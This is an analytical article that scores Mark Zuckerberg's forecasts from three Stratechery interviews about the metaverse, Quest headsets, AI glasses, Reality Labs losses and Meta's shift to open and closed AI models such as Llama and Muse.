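# Mark Zuckerberg's Stratechery interviews, 2021–2025: what he predicted and what happened

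## What are the three interviews, and how can their predictions be scored?

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He gave three long interviews to Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes *Stratechery*, a subscription newsletter on the business and strategy of technology. The interviews on 26 October 2021 and 11 October 2022 are mostly about the metaverse, and the one on 28 April 2025 is mostly about artificial intelligence. Zuckerberg makes predictions in all three, some with dates attached.

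Zuckerberg reorganised Meta around the "metaverse" in 2021. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse*, he calls it an "embodied Internet", meaning shared three-dimensional spaces that people enter instead of looking at on a screen. A virtual reality (VR) headset, such as Meta's Quest, replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated one. Augmented reality (AR) glasses lay digital images over the wearer's view of the physical world. AI glasses, a later and simpler product, have cameras, microphones and an AI assistant, with or without a display. Meta's Reality Labs division builds all of this hardware and the metaverse software.

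The third interview uses different terms. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, video or code. Meta's main family of generative models was Llama, first released in 2023; a family named Muse followed in 2026. Llama models are open, meaning anyone may download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", though companies that release open models usually don't release the training data and code. Meta AI is the company's assistant, available inside its other apps and as a separate app. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them.

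### The occasions

Thompson held the first interview two days before Connect, Facebook's yearly VR and AR event, where Zuckerberg announced that the company would now be called Meta. Thompson had watched the keynote film in advance but did not know the new name, so he said "NewCo" instead. Zuckerberg told him that the film described what the company hoped to build over roughly ten years, rather than running through the year's products as usual. The blogger John Gruber, who has a podcast with Thompson, called the film a series of concept videos and "a statement of intent" in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2021), and wrote that the interview had somewhat changed his mind about the keynote's purpose. At the end of the interview, Thompson said he looked forward to checking in a decade later.

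Zuckerberg returned to Stratechery within a year for *An Interview With Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, which took place while Meta was broadcasting its next Connect keynote. The occasion was a partnership to bring Microsoft's office software to Quest headsets. Nadella began alone, Zuckerberg joined about two minutes in, and Nadella left after twenty minutes. Thompson then pressed Zuckerberg harder on timing than he had in 2021. He brought up General Magic, a 1990s company whose pocket communicator resembled an iPhone but came a decade too early, and asked whether Zuckerberg now had a clearer idea of when the technology would be useful. Near the end, Thompson asked what he called "a couple of quick" questions about AI, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

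The third interview, *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI and the Evolution*, came two and a half years later, in person at Meta's headquarters. It took place on the Monday before LlamaCon, a new conference for developers who build with Llama, and two days before Meta's quarterly results. Meta had briefed Thompson on some of the announcements and given him early access to the Meta AI app. Thompson opened by listing the developer platforms that Facebook had launched since 2007, most of which had been shut down or much reduced, and asked whether Zuckerberg found that disappointing.

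Thompson's introduction to the 2025 interview names only those of 2021 and 2022 as earlier ones, so there was none in 2023 or 2024. Meta released its first three generations of Llama between the 2022 and 2025 interviews, which therefore show Zuckerberg before and after his turn to AI but include no forecast made during it. Stratechery's *Meta AI* topic page and *Interview* archive list no later interview with him as of 3 December 2026, the date of the site's newest interview. The closest is a 2026 interview with the editor Jeremy Stern about writing a profile of Zuckerberg.

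### Thompson's questions

Thompson has written Stratechery since 2013 and has made his living from it since 2014. He states on the site's *About* page that no company pays him for an opinion, that he holds no individual stocks in companies he covers and that most of his income comes from subscribers. His views on Meta are often friendly. On Stratechery's *Meta* page, the summary of one article says that "the long-term bet on Mark Zuckerberg still seems worth making". In 2026, in *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote the speech he thought Zuckerberg should give investors on the next results call.

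Thompson is also a critic, chiefly of Zuckerberg's wish to own a platform on which other companies build. In the January 2026 podcast *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint*, he talked about how that "obsession" had harmed Meta. His questions follow from these interests and are good on strategy, costs and who depends on whom. Few of them start from the view that Meta should not be building these things at all. When Zuckerberg described fully automated advertising in 2025, Thompson told him he was preaching to the choir.

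In 2021 Zuckerberg's side set no limits on subjects, but Thompson chose to focus on the new vision and leave out "the current controversies about Facebook". That week, newspapers were publishing stories from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from the company. The controversies still came up indirectly when Thompson asked how the world would differ if Facebook had never existed. Zuckerberg conceded that he should have invested much earlier in work on harmful content, privacy and elections.

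The omission in 2025 was partly due to scheduling. Just before the interview, Thompson learned that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had also talked to Zuckerberg, largely about models and competitors, and he referred his readers to that interview for the details of Llama. Patel's interview has chapters titled "Intelligence explosion" and "Monetizing AGI", so Zuckerberg's silence on these topics in Stratechery is weak evidence of what he thought about them that April.

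None of the three interviews contains the word "superintelligence" or discusses AI as a catastrophic risk. AGI comes up once, in 2025, when Zuckerberg predicts that rising productivity will leave people more time for entertainment. The interviews come closest to discussing the safety of open models when Thompson credits Zuckerberg with overcoming a "perhaps well-intentioned, but misplaced reticence" about making them widely available. Thompson then asks how Meta profits from doing so, and Zuckerberg answers that question. Three months after the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg published his letter on "personal superintelligence", which the technology writer M.G. Siegler called a "spartan memo" in *Super Ultra Megaintelligence™*.

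### Rules for scoring

Many of Zuckerberg's statements about the future are plans or hopes rather than predictions. He is forecasting when he talks about what customers will buy, what rivals will do or how soon a technology will mature, because he does not control the result. When he talks about what Meta will ship or charge, he is announcing a plan. If Meta carries it out, that is a sign that the company does what its chief executive says, not that he has foresight. He also voices hopes, usually with the word "hopefully", as when he said in 2021 that competing companies would hopefully share some open standards. If a hope is not fulfilled, it should not count as a wrong forecast.

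Each claim gets one of five marks. It is *met* if what he predicted happened by the date he gave, *partly met* if a substantial part of it did, and *failed* if the date has passed without it. It is *not yet due* if the date is after December 2026, and *too vague to score* if no outcome could plainly contradict it. If he gave a range of dates, the later one counts, but an early date that passed with little progress is still worth noting.

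Zuckerberg says "I think" in almost every answer, so the phrase is no guide to his confidence, but "I would guess" and "I wouldn't be surprised if" do give some indication of it. In 2021 he attached the condition "if we keep doing well" to a forecast about headset sales, which added nothing because doing well was what he was forecasting. A listener can also make a claim stronger by repeating it, as Thompson did in 2022. Zuckerberg said he saw nothing that would stop the two of them from talking as holograms in five years, and a few minutes later Thompson repeated this as a statement that they would.

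A finer measure would be possible if Zuckerberg had given probabilities. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. But Zuckerberg gave Thompson phrases like "highly confident" and "a reasonable shot", and converting those into numbers would be guesswork.

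The Quest login prediction is easy to score. Facebook had required headset buyers to sign in with a Facebook account, and in 2021 Thompson asked whether Zuckerberg regretted it. Zuckerberg said this was "not the direction we're going to go in going forward". He said people worried that their VR activity would show up on Facebook, or that the headset would stop working if they lost or closed their Facebook account. He wanted a company-wide account like Microsoft's or Apple's, not one tied to a single product. Meta began introducing a separate Meta account in August 2022, ten months after the interview. The prediction counts as *met*, but it was a plan entirely within his control and had no deadline.

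Zuckerberg's prediction about WhatsApp in the United States is harder to score. Meta bought the messaging app in 2014, and it dominates in much of the world, but Americans have tended to use iMessage, which Apple builds into the iPhone. In April 2025 Zuckerberg told Thompson that iMessage would probably remain the main American messaging platform "for at least two to three more years until WhatsApp overtakes it". This is a forecast because American users will decide the outcome. The earliest WhatsApp would overtake iMessage is between April 2027 and April 2028, so the forecast is *not yet due*.

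The date could prove him wrong only if WhatsApp passed iMessage too early. Had it done so in 2026, he would have been wrong, but if it has still not done so in 2030, he can point to the words "at least". Two days after the interview, on Meta's results call, he gave no date and expressed only a hope. Aaj English TV's *WhatsApp surpasses 3b users, says Meta CEO* quotes him as saying of the American market, "We hope to become the leader over time."

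The available figures show growth but not the size of the gap. Fortune (2024) reported Meta's own count of 100 million monthly American users in July 2024, and Zuckerberg gave Thompson the same round number nine months later. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed 5,022 adults between February and June 2025, and 32% said they used WhatsApp, according to the Public Relations Society of America's summary, *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026). The share in 2021 was 23%, according to MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma*. That is a rise of a little over two percentage points a year, and at the same pace just under 40% of adults would use WhatsApp by the spring of 2028. Pew interviewed people by phone in 2021 but had moved mostly to web and mail by 2025, so some of the rise may come from the change of method. Pew's figure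 also counts anyone who ever opens WhatsApp as a user, even if they send nearly all of their messages through iMessage. A fair test would need a survey that asks Americans which app they message with most.

### Zuckerberg's own standard, and his interest in the answer

Zuckerberg would probably object to a simple count of hits and misses. Asked in 2025 about the difference between what he had wanted Meta to be and what it had become, he compared his work to baseball, saying that bets need not succeed "even half the time" if the successful ones go far enough. Thompson added that a batter who fails two times in three can reach the Hall of Fame. This reasoning is sound for an investor. If all bets cost the same and one in three succeeds, the investor makes money as long as the winners return more than three times their stake. Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to AI. He listed four business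 opportunities and said that big successes in two or three would cover even the "massive" cost of training.

However, the comparison with batting doesn't hold when bets differ greatly in size, because a batter risks the same on every swing and a company does not. It also applies to choosing investments rather than making predictions. Someone can be right to fund a project that has a one-in-three chance and still be wrong to tell the public that it will work. The later sections therefore cover whether each claim came true before covering whether the money was well spent.

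Zuckerberg's claims probably lean towards optimism, because all three interviews fell within two days of a Meta event and he had something to promote each time. In 2021 he told Thompson that the keynote film was meant for developers, employees, recruits, partners and consumers. He wanted engineers to see his company as the most exciting place to work on the metaverse. When he makes a forecast to these people, he is also trying to make it come true, because developers write software for a headset if they expect others to buy it. His doubts and admissions deserve more trust, because he gained nothing by telling Thompson that Meta AI was weak in the United States, or that he had been slow to understand TikTok.

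Zuckerberg is a much better source on his own priorities, because he controls the company. He said in 2025 that he does not have to "worry about making the quarter" to keep his job, and that he could raise spending while revenue fell short and the share price dropped. Meta's budget tends to reflect his stated priorities. That April, he had talked to other companies about sharing the cost of training Llama and none had agreed, so he was planning Meta's finances on the assumption that it would pay for everything itself.

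## What did he predict for the metaverse, headsets and glasses, and what happened?

Zuckerberg made most of his hardware forecasts in 2021 and 2022, when the metaverse was Meta's main new project. The table lists them in the order he made them, with "plan" or "hope" in brackets next to claims that were not really forecasts.

| Claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
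| VR better than laptops for almost every use | Oct 2021 | 2025 to 2030 | Early date missed; Meta is slowing its VR work | Not yet due |
| Quest at least as big as Xbox or PlayStation | Oct 2021 | "Not so far off" | Far behind PlayStation, and sales are falling | Failed |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars in digital commerce (hope) | Oct 2021 | 2030 | Little sign of it in Meta's revenue | Not yet due |
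| Digital goods that work on rival platforms (hope) | Oct 2021 | None | No general system exists | Too vague to score |
| Lowest possible fees for creators (plan) | Oct 2021 | None | Meta set fees of up to 47.5% in 2022 | Failed |
| AR glasses at least a few years off | Oct 2021 | None | Glasses with a small display came in 2025 | Met |
| Discreet messaging with glasses and a wristband | Oct 2021 | None | On sale since September 2025; popularity unclear | Partly met |
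| Work as the next big step in VR use | Oct 2022 | None | Meta has dropped Quest Pro and Workrooms | Failed |
| Quest Pro 2 might sell far more than Quest Pro | Oct 2022 | None | Meta never released one | Failed |
| Conversation by hologram possible | Oct 2022 | Oct 2027 | Done in VR headsets, not in AR glasses | Not yet due |
| "Reasonable shot" at near-equal time in VR and AR | Oct 2022 | 2032 | Meta now favours glasses | Not yet due |
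| Glasses "by far the bigger thing" | Apr 2025 | None | Glasses are growing while Quest shrinks | Partly met |
| VR as the television of the future | Apr 2025 | None | Meta is selling its next headset as a cinema | Too vague to score |
| Every pair of glasses an AI pair | Apr 2025 | 2035 | Well under 1% of wearers buy a pair each year | Not yet due |
| A product based on the Orion prototype (plan) | Apr 2025 | "A few years" | No product yet | Not yet due |

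### Laptops and games consoles

Zuckerberg made his boldest claim in 2021, when he told Stratechery he "would guess" that by the end of the decade, "or even by the middle of the decade", VR devices would start to be clearly better than computers for almost every use. Judged by the later date, the forecast stays open until 2030. But the middle of the decade has passed, and few people would choose a Quest over a laptop to write a report or fill in a spreadsheet.

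Meta is in no hurry to change that, and has announced no new Quest. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that the company told investors on 21 October 2026 that Reality Labs' quarterly revenue had fallen 6% in a year, to $443 million, because it had sold fewer Quests. Its next VR product, the Meta VR Glasses, goes on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. The glasses weigh about 100 grams and get their computing power from a separate box, connected by a cable. They might fix one of the Quest's worst faults for work, its weight on the face. Even so, Zuckerberg said in 2021 that first versions are rarely the blockbusters, and Meta would have less than four years to turn this one into something that beats a laptop at nearly everything.

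In 2021 Zuckerberg placed VR somewhere between the computer and the television. In the 2025 Stratechery interview *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he expected it to replace tablets and many televisions, and he no longer mentioned laptops. His reasoning was partly optical. AR glasses can only add light to what the wearer already sees, so they cannot produce a true black or hide a bright room, whereas a VR headset blocks out the room and can show anything. That is a good argument for watching films in VR, but he gave no date, and almost any amount of film-watching in headsets would fit the prediction.

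The console forecast has gone worse. In 2021 Zuckerberg thought Quest would be at least as big as Xbox and PlayStation in the "not so far off future". He had some reason to think so, since he estimated that Quest 2 sold about seven times as many units as the first Quest. The Verge reported in early 2023 that Meta had told employees it had sold nearly 20 million Quests, four years after the first one came out. By the end of that March, Sony had sold 38 million PlayStation 5s in less than two and a half years, and it passed 80 million in 2025. Microsoft does not publish Xbox sales, but Quest is probably less far behind Xbox. Zuckerberg set no deadline, but after five years, with Quest sales falling and no successor announced, it seems fair to mark the forecast as failed.

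He predicted the design of the headset more accurately. In 2022 he told Stratechery that the success of Quest 2 had settled the basic design of Meta's headsets for at least five years. Quest 3 and Quest 3S kept that design, with the computer inside the headset, and the VR Glasses will be the first to change it.

### Quest Pro, Microsoft and work

In 2022 Zuckerberg called work "the next big step function" in the use of VR. He said consumers would pay $300 to $500 for a Quest, while professionals would pay $1,500 or $2,000, about what they pay for a good laptop. He pointed out that people buy 200 million new PCs a year, mainly for work.

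Thompson liked the plan because he already had a theory that VR would spread from work to home, as PCs had in the 1980s. VR is hard to appreciate without trying it, but employers can hand out headsets, and some workers may then want one at home. He asked aloud whether this was confirmation bias. He had been holding weekly team meetings in Workrooms, Meta's VR meeting app, and in 2022 he called such meetings VR's killer app. But he had noticed the main obstacle a year earlier, when he remarked that you have to sit down, put on the headset and log in.

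Microsoft was to supply what companies already trusted: Teams meetings inside VR, its office software, Windows streamed from the cloud, and the tools IT departments use to manage devices and logins. Nadella put Teams first. He also said Microsoft looks at who is investing and which device has the most users, then makes good software for it, which committed the company to rather little.

Meta began selling the Quest Pro at $1,500 in October 2022, cut the price to $1,000 five months later and had stopped selling it by early 2025. Microsoft delivered part of its side of the partnership, including Xbox cloud gaming in December 2023. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would close Workrooms the following month and stop selling headsets and management software to businesses, which strongly suggests that companies had not been buying many.

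The forecast about a Quest Pro 2 failed along with the rest of the plan. Zuckerberg had said he "wouldn't be surprised" if it sold significantly more than the first, but Meta never released one. One could generously count the VR Glasses as a late successor, since they cost about as much and Meta pitches them partly as a workspace, but nobody has bought a pair yet.

Zuckerberg's priorities may have made the Quest Pro less useful for office work. He had insisted on sensors that track the wearer's eyes and face, so that an avatar could smile or make eye contact. The sensors added cost and bulk and used battery and processing power. Thompson was impressed by the face tracking but wanted a sharper display, because he hoped to view his computer screens in the headset. Zuckerberg called his choice "a deep bet" that connection between people mattered more than working alone. A year later, Meta left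 both kinds of sensor out of Quest 3.

### Horizon and the metaverse economy

Horizon Worlds is Meta's own metaverse, where users build and visit 3D spaces. Zuckerberg told Thompson in 2022 that he saw it as "more the web of the Metaverse", with separate VR apps as the equivalent of an app store. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, although Meta had aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. In February 2026 Meta separated it from the Quest platform and said it would be almost exclusively a mobile product. People will therefore mostly view Horizon on a screen, the opposite of the "embodied Internet" he had promised.

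He had also explained how Meta would make money from the metaverse. It would sell devices at cost or below, keep fees for creators "as low as possible" so that the economy grew, and later earn money from scarce things such as advertising space and placement in search results. Six months after that interview, Meta announced its fees for creators who sold virtual goods in Horizon Worlds. The Quest store took 30% of a sale and Horizon took a quarter of the remaining 70%, for a total of 47.5%, well above Apple's usual maximum of 30%. Meta set these fees itself, so this was a broken plan rather than a bad forecast.

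Meta kept its promise about hardware prices for longer. It sold Quests cheaply for years, which contributed to the losses at Reality Labs. That policy now seems to be ending. UploadVR reports that internal memos from December 2025 describe a gaming headset that would be a large upgrade on Quest 3 and that Meta would sell without a subsidy.

Zuckerberg hoped in 2021 that people could take their avatars, digital clothes and tools from one company's platform to another's. Thompson suggested this might be easier if one company ran everything, but Zuckerberg said he expected something more "peer-to-peer". Little of this has happened. Meta let Instagram users display NFTs, tokens that record ownership of a digital item outside any one company's systems, but dropped the feature in March 2023. Most virtual clothes still work only on the platform where people bought them.

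He also hoped for hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce in the metaverse by 2030. That figure covers the whole industry, so Meta's revenue is only indirect evidence, but Reality Labs takes in less than $500 million in a typical quarter, much of it from hardware. Whether the target is met will also depend on what counts as part of the metaverse. Players already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on items in ordinary video games, and including those would bring the total much closer to the target.

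### Glasses and the wristband

Zuckerberg's predictions about glasses were more accurate. In 2021 he cautiously and correctly estimated that AR glasses were "at least a few years away". Meta released its first glasses with a display four years later, and they show a small screen in the right lens, much less than the holograms he had in mind.

He was more specific about messaging, describing someone in a meeting who wears glasses and a wristband and can read and answer messages without anyone noticing. The wristband would use electromyography (EMG), which picks up the electrical signals that make muscles move, so a slight finger movement would be enough to give a command. The Meta Ray-Ban Display went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2025 for $799, together with a wristband called the Neural Band, according to TechCabal's *Every product announced at Meta Connect 2025* (2025). At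 the launch, Tom's Guide (2025) reported on a way to type with the wristband.

That is close to what he had described, but he ran the company that was going to build it, and Facebook had bought CTRL-labs, a startup that made such wristbands, in 2019. His claim that discreet messaging would be one of the "killer use cases" for AR depended on other people, and it is still unproven. Meta had planned to bring the glasses to Canada, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in early 2026, but postponed this in January, citing strong American demand and limited stock. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows how many pairs Meta has sold or what people do with them.

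The simpler Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, most of which have no display, are selling well. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes them with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Quest headsets had averaged about five million sales a year up to early 2023. Zuckerberg's claim that glasses will be "by far the bigger thing" therefore looks right about which will be bigger, but it is too early to tell whether the gap will be that large. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in revenue from glasses offset only part of the fall in Quest sales. That comparison probably understates how well the glasses sold, because Meta shares the income with EssilorLuxottica.

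His prediction that every existing pair of glasses will be an AI pair within ten years is far more demanding. He put the number of people who wear glasses at one to two billion. If it is one billion and they replace their glasses every two and a half years, they would buy 400 million pairs a year. For all of those to be AI glasses by 2035, the industry would have to increase annual sales from seven million by about 50% a year for ten years. Smartphone sales grew that fast for part of their early history, but smartphones were not competing with ordinary glasses, which can cost $100 and never need charging. Price will matter a lot, and the guide *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists Ray-Ban Meta Audio, Meta's first glasses without a camera, at $349.

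### Holograms

In 2022, Zuckerberg thought it possible that by October 2027 he and Thompson would record the podcast in AR glasses. Thompson would be in Taiwan but appear as a hologram in Meta's headquarters, and Zuckerberg could hand him a 3D model of a device.

Something similar happened within a year. In September 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Zuckerberg through Quest Pro headsets, and each man saw a lifelike moving image of the other's face. The face sensors that had made the Quest Pro expensive were useful for this. But Meta had scanned both men in detail beforehand, and they met in VR against a dark background, not in a real room.

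The forecast as he phrased it requires only that Meta show such a conversation is possible in AR glasses, which it could perhaps do by October 2027 with prototypes like Orion, the holographic glasses it showed in 2024. Thompson is much less likely to be able to buy a pair by then. Asked in 2025 when Orion would become a product, Zuckerberg said "The goal is a few years, and we'll see how we do." In October 2026, as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*, he told investors that holograms in everyday glasses "will come through VR first", and that Meta would slow this part of its investment to prioritize personal superintelligence.

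His forecast for 2032 also depends on that investment. He saw a "reasonable shot" that people would spend almost as much time in VR as in AR, because he thought the average American still spent more time with a television and computer than with a phone. A weakness of this forecast is that it could also come true if hardly anyone used either.

### Was Meta three years early or fifteen?

In 2022, Thompson asked Zuckerberg about General Magic, a company that was a decade too early. Zuckerberg answered that being three to five years ahead is expensive but builds a technological lead, while being ten to fifteen years ahead is "really tough". He thought Meta was three to five years ahead, and cited Quest 2 as evidence.

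He wanted Meta to be early because he thought it would probably lose if it arrived at the same time as Apple, Google and Amazon, which had decades of experience with operating systems and hardware. He expected that customers would have to own one or two good Meta devices before they trusted the brand. He also thought an early company could influence what people expected from a headset. He accepted that being early would cost billions of dollars more than perfect timing, and he saw VR as a way to develop the software and tracking that AR would later need.

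Reality Labs lost $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023, $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. By the middle of 2026 its losses since late 2020 were close to $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026), and a third-quarter loss of $4.13 billion brought the total to about $92 billion. In the third quarter the division spent roughly ten dollars for every dollar it took in. Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff, some 1,500 people, in January 2026 and closed three game studios. It expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg says the division should move towards profit after that.

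The best case for him is that Meta now leads in a new kind of device that its rivals are trying to copy. It had sold camera glasses with Ray-Ban since 2021, so it had a product, a partner and shops ready when AI assistants became good enough to make the glasses useful. Starting three to five years early was about right for that. The wristband came directly from Meta's long research programme, and no competitor would have had much reason to pay for it in 2019. Zuckerberg told Thompson in 2025 that Apple had restarted its glasses programme after seeing the Ray-Bans do well.

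But most of that spending contributed little to the popular glasses. They are ordinary frames with a camera, speakers, microphones and a phone connection, none of which required a virtual world or a Quest headset. Meta was early with the frames, but it was also lucky with AI, which Zuckerberg had expected to arrive after holograms. He conceded in 2025 that far fewer people would be using AI glasses without the growth in AI.

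VR fits the General Magic comparison much better. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, and twelve years later Zuckerberg is telling investors to wait for breakthroughs. If three to five years had been the right estimate in 2022, a large headset market should be appearing between late 2025 and late 2027. Quest sales are falling instead, and Meta's hopes for that period depend on a $1,300 pair of VR glasses that is not yet on sale.

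## How did AI and open models displace the metaverse, and how have his AI forecasts fared?

In October 2022 Zuckerberg expected AI to help Meta build the metaverse. He told Stratechery about a demonstration in which someone made a Horizon world by talking to an assistant, which added two palm trees, changed the clouds to cumulonimbus and started music. A creator then needed a few weeks to build a simple battle royale game, in which players fight until one is left, and he thought better tools might cut that to an afternoon. This forecast counts as *met*, though mostly outside Horizon, because a coding assistant can now write a simple game in an afternoon for someone who can't program. He also said that computer-controlled characters in games would "get better and better", which is *too vague to score*.

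Thompson had believed that Meta's money and data would give it a lasting lead in AI. The spread of free image generators that summer had made him less confident, and he asked whether everyone would soon have the same tools. Zuckerberg didn't much care whether people made their photos in Instagram or another company's app, as long as they posted them. He thought Meta needed to be better at ranking feeds, recommending posts and choosing adverts, where he expected "a sustainable advantage".

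His advertising forecast has no end date, but after four years it seems fair to mark it as *met*. On its July 2026 results call, Meta (2026) reported second-quarter advertising revenue of $59.4 billion, 27% more than a year earlier. Zuckerberg said on the call that no other company's reported advertising business was growing as fast in dollars. For a while he stayed calm about other people's tools. In the spring of 2025 ChatGPT users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and he told Thompson it was "a cool thing". But Meta has since built its own image and video models, so he evidently does care who makes the tools.

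He did not foresee that chatbots would become a mass product. The AI agents he described in 2022 were characters inside games, although Meta had put an experimental chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online two months earlier. ChatGPT showed that people wanted to talk to an AI without a virtual world around it.

### From the metaverse to general intelligence

Zuckerberg changed course within months. On 27 February 2023 he announced on Facebook that Meta was combining its generative AI teams into one product group. Two weeks later, in a letter to staff about efficiency, he called AI the company's largest single investment but said the metaverse remained central. Meta had released the first Llama to approved researchers that February, and the weights leaked online within about a week. In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses. On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg said in an Instagram video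 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and release it openly if it could do so responsibly.

Meta could move this fast partly because it already had the chips. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had ordered a large number of graphics processors in 2022 to help Reels, its short-video format, catch up with TikTok. He had then doubled the order in case something else needed them. He planned well for uncertainty, though he didn't know what the other use would be.

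At the end of the 2025 interview, Thompson asked Zuckerberg whether he was still happy with the name Meta. Zuckerberg said he was, but that the order of events had surprised him. In 2021, he said, he would have guessed that "the fully holographic world" would come before AI. He added that both were "parts of the same vision", and that glasses would be fundamental to both.

Thompson gives a less flattering explanation in a speech he invented for Zuckerberg, dated July 2026, in which Zuckerberg confesses to having been "obsessed with becoming a platform". On this view, Reality Labs was another attempt to become one, after Facebook's early efforts to host other companies' games and payments. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson adds that advertising and platforms don't mix well, because a platform has to put other companies' products in front of users, while an advertising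 business wants their attention for itself. He thinks Apple "saved Facebook from itself" by stopping it from running a platform on the iPhone, because Facebook then filled the whole screen with its own posts and adverts.

Zuckerberg remembers this as a loss. He told Thompson that games and apps had made up about 20% of Facebook's business when it went public in 2012, and that Apple's rules left them without much of a future. He believes Facebook could have become what it is today "and also done more". That can't be tested, but advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which fits Thompson's argument better.

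Their explanations are compatible. Zuckerberg's explains the AI glasses, and he had already linked AI with glasses in the January 2024 video, so he didn't invent the connection for Thompson. It explains Llama less well, since a language model that developers download has little to do with holograms, but Llama is obviously something to build on. There is also evidence against an obsession with platforms. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that he had once looked up to Microsoft and thought developer platforms were "really cool", but that he was now "less focused on that". When chips were scarce, he wanted them for adverts and recommendations before developers. But in the autumn of 2026, Meta announced a platform for large companies. Stratechery called this "a big mistake" for a company that could own the consumer market for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

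### Why give a model away?

Zuckerberg's grudge against Apple was part of his case for open models. He said Meta's experience of "pretty arbitrary restrictions" on phones had made it keener to offer developers something no other company could restrict. OpenAI and Anthropic can change their closed models overnight, refuse certain requests and limit how far customers can adapt the models, whereas a developer who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using them whatever Meta does.

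He also expected that if many developers used Llama, the chipmaker Nvidia would adjust its products to run it well, which would lower Meta's own costs. Thompson brought up the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its data-centre designs and got cheaper equipment once manufacturers built to them. Meta also had little to lose, because it needed its own model anyway and, as Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, selling access to models was not its business model.

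This was a good argument as long as developers chose Llama. If they chose another company's open model, Nvidia would have more reason to optimise for that one. Zuckerberg himself noted that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were releasing open models, but he took this as evidence that openness was winning.

He had predicted that open models would become the type developers used most in 2025, and in April of that year he told Thompson this was "probably going to be the case". The prediction failed. OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, found in a study of its own traffic that open models handled about a third of the text by late 2025. DeepSeek's models handled more than three times as much text as Llama. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in closed models, put the open share of large companies'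 AI use at 11% that year. Neither count includes everything developers run on their own machines, but that use would have to be enormous for open models to have led.

In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg made a bolder forecast, that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and it failed too. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, three weeks before the third interview, and disappointed many developers. Meta had entered a specially tuned version on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked near the top, but the one Meta released ranked far lower. When Thompson raised this, Zuckerberg said a team had "steered" a version to do well there, and that this showed how adaptable the model was. That may be true, but the score misled anyone who assumed it belonged to the model they could download.

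Meta had also previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta never released it.

The Llama API did not last much longer as a separate idea. An API lets a developer's program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Zuckerberg wanted one because open models are inconvenient to run, and the companies that hosted Llama sometimes introduced bugs or compressed it to save money. Meta would offer a "reference implementation", a plain, reliable version priced close to cost. Thompson suspected that something so cheap would grow into a big business, but Zuckerberg guessed that it would stay "pretty low on the list" of uses for Meta's chips. Meta opened a free preview the day after the interview. By July 2026, Zuckerberg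 was telling investors about a new public API for Muse, and he listed APIs first among the things Meta could sell to businesses. Thompson was right that Meta was heading toward a bigger API business, though the product was no longer Llama.

### Closed, then partly open

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in the new family, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. This was probably because it now had a model it could charge for, although monkfrom.earth's *What Meta Is Actually Betting On with Muse Spark* describes commentators as split over whether Meta had closed its models because it had won or because it had lost. Zuckerberg had told Thompson that the decision to open a model came "downstream" of the decision to build it for Meta's own products, so he could always reconsider openness. He had also begun to give safety reasons for being selective about which models to open.

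He partly reversed the policy in August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a report on his essay of that month, says that Meta was opening the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released the Muse Spark weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The "US" in the title is a large qualification, because Chinese companies have led the open-weight market, according to Mousicos's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (2026).

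Meta tuned the model to run on Apple's computers, and Hardy (2026), in *Meta and Apple team up to bring powerful open-weight AI to Macs*, reports that the companies worked together on it. That is a little surprising given what Zuckerberg has said about Apple, but Apple lets Mac owners install almost anything, so a Mac has few of the restrictions he resents on the iPhone. A user needs two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which together can hold the whole model at one byte per parameter. Most developers will rent it from a hosting company instead, as they did with Llama.

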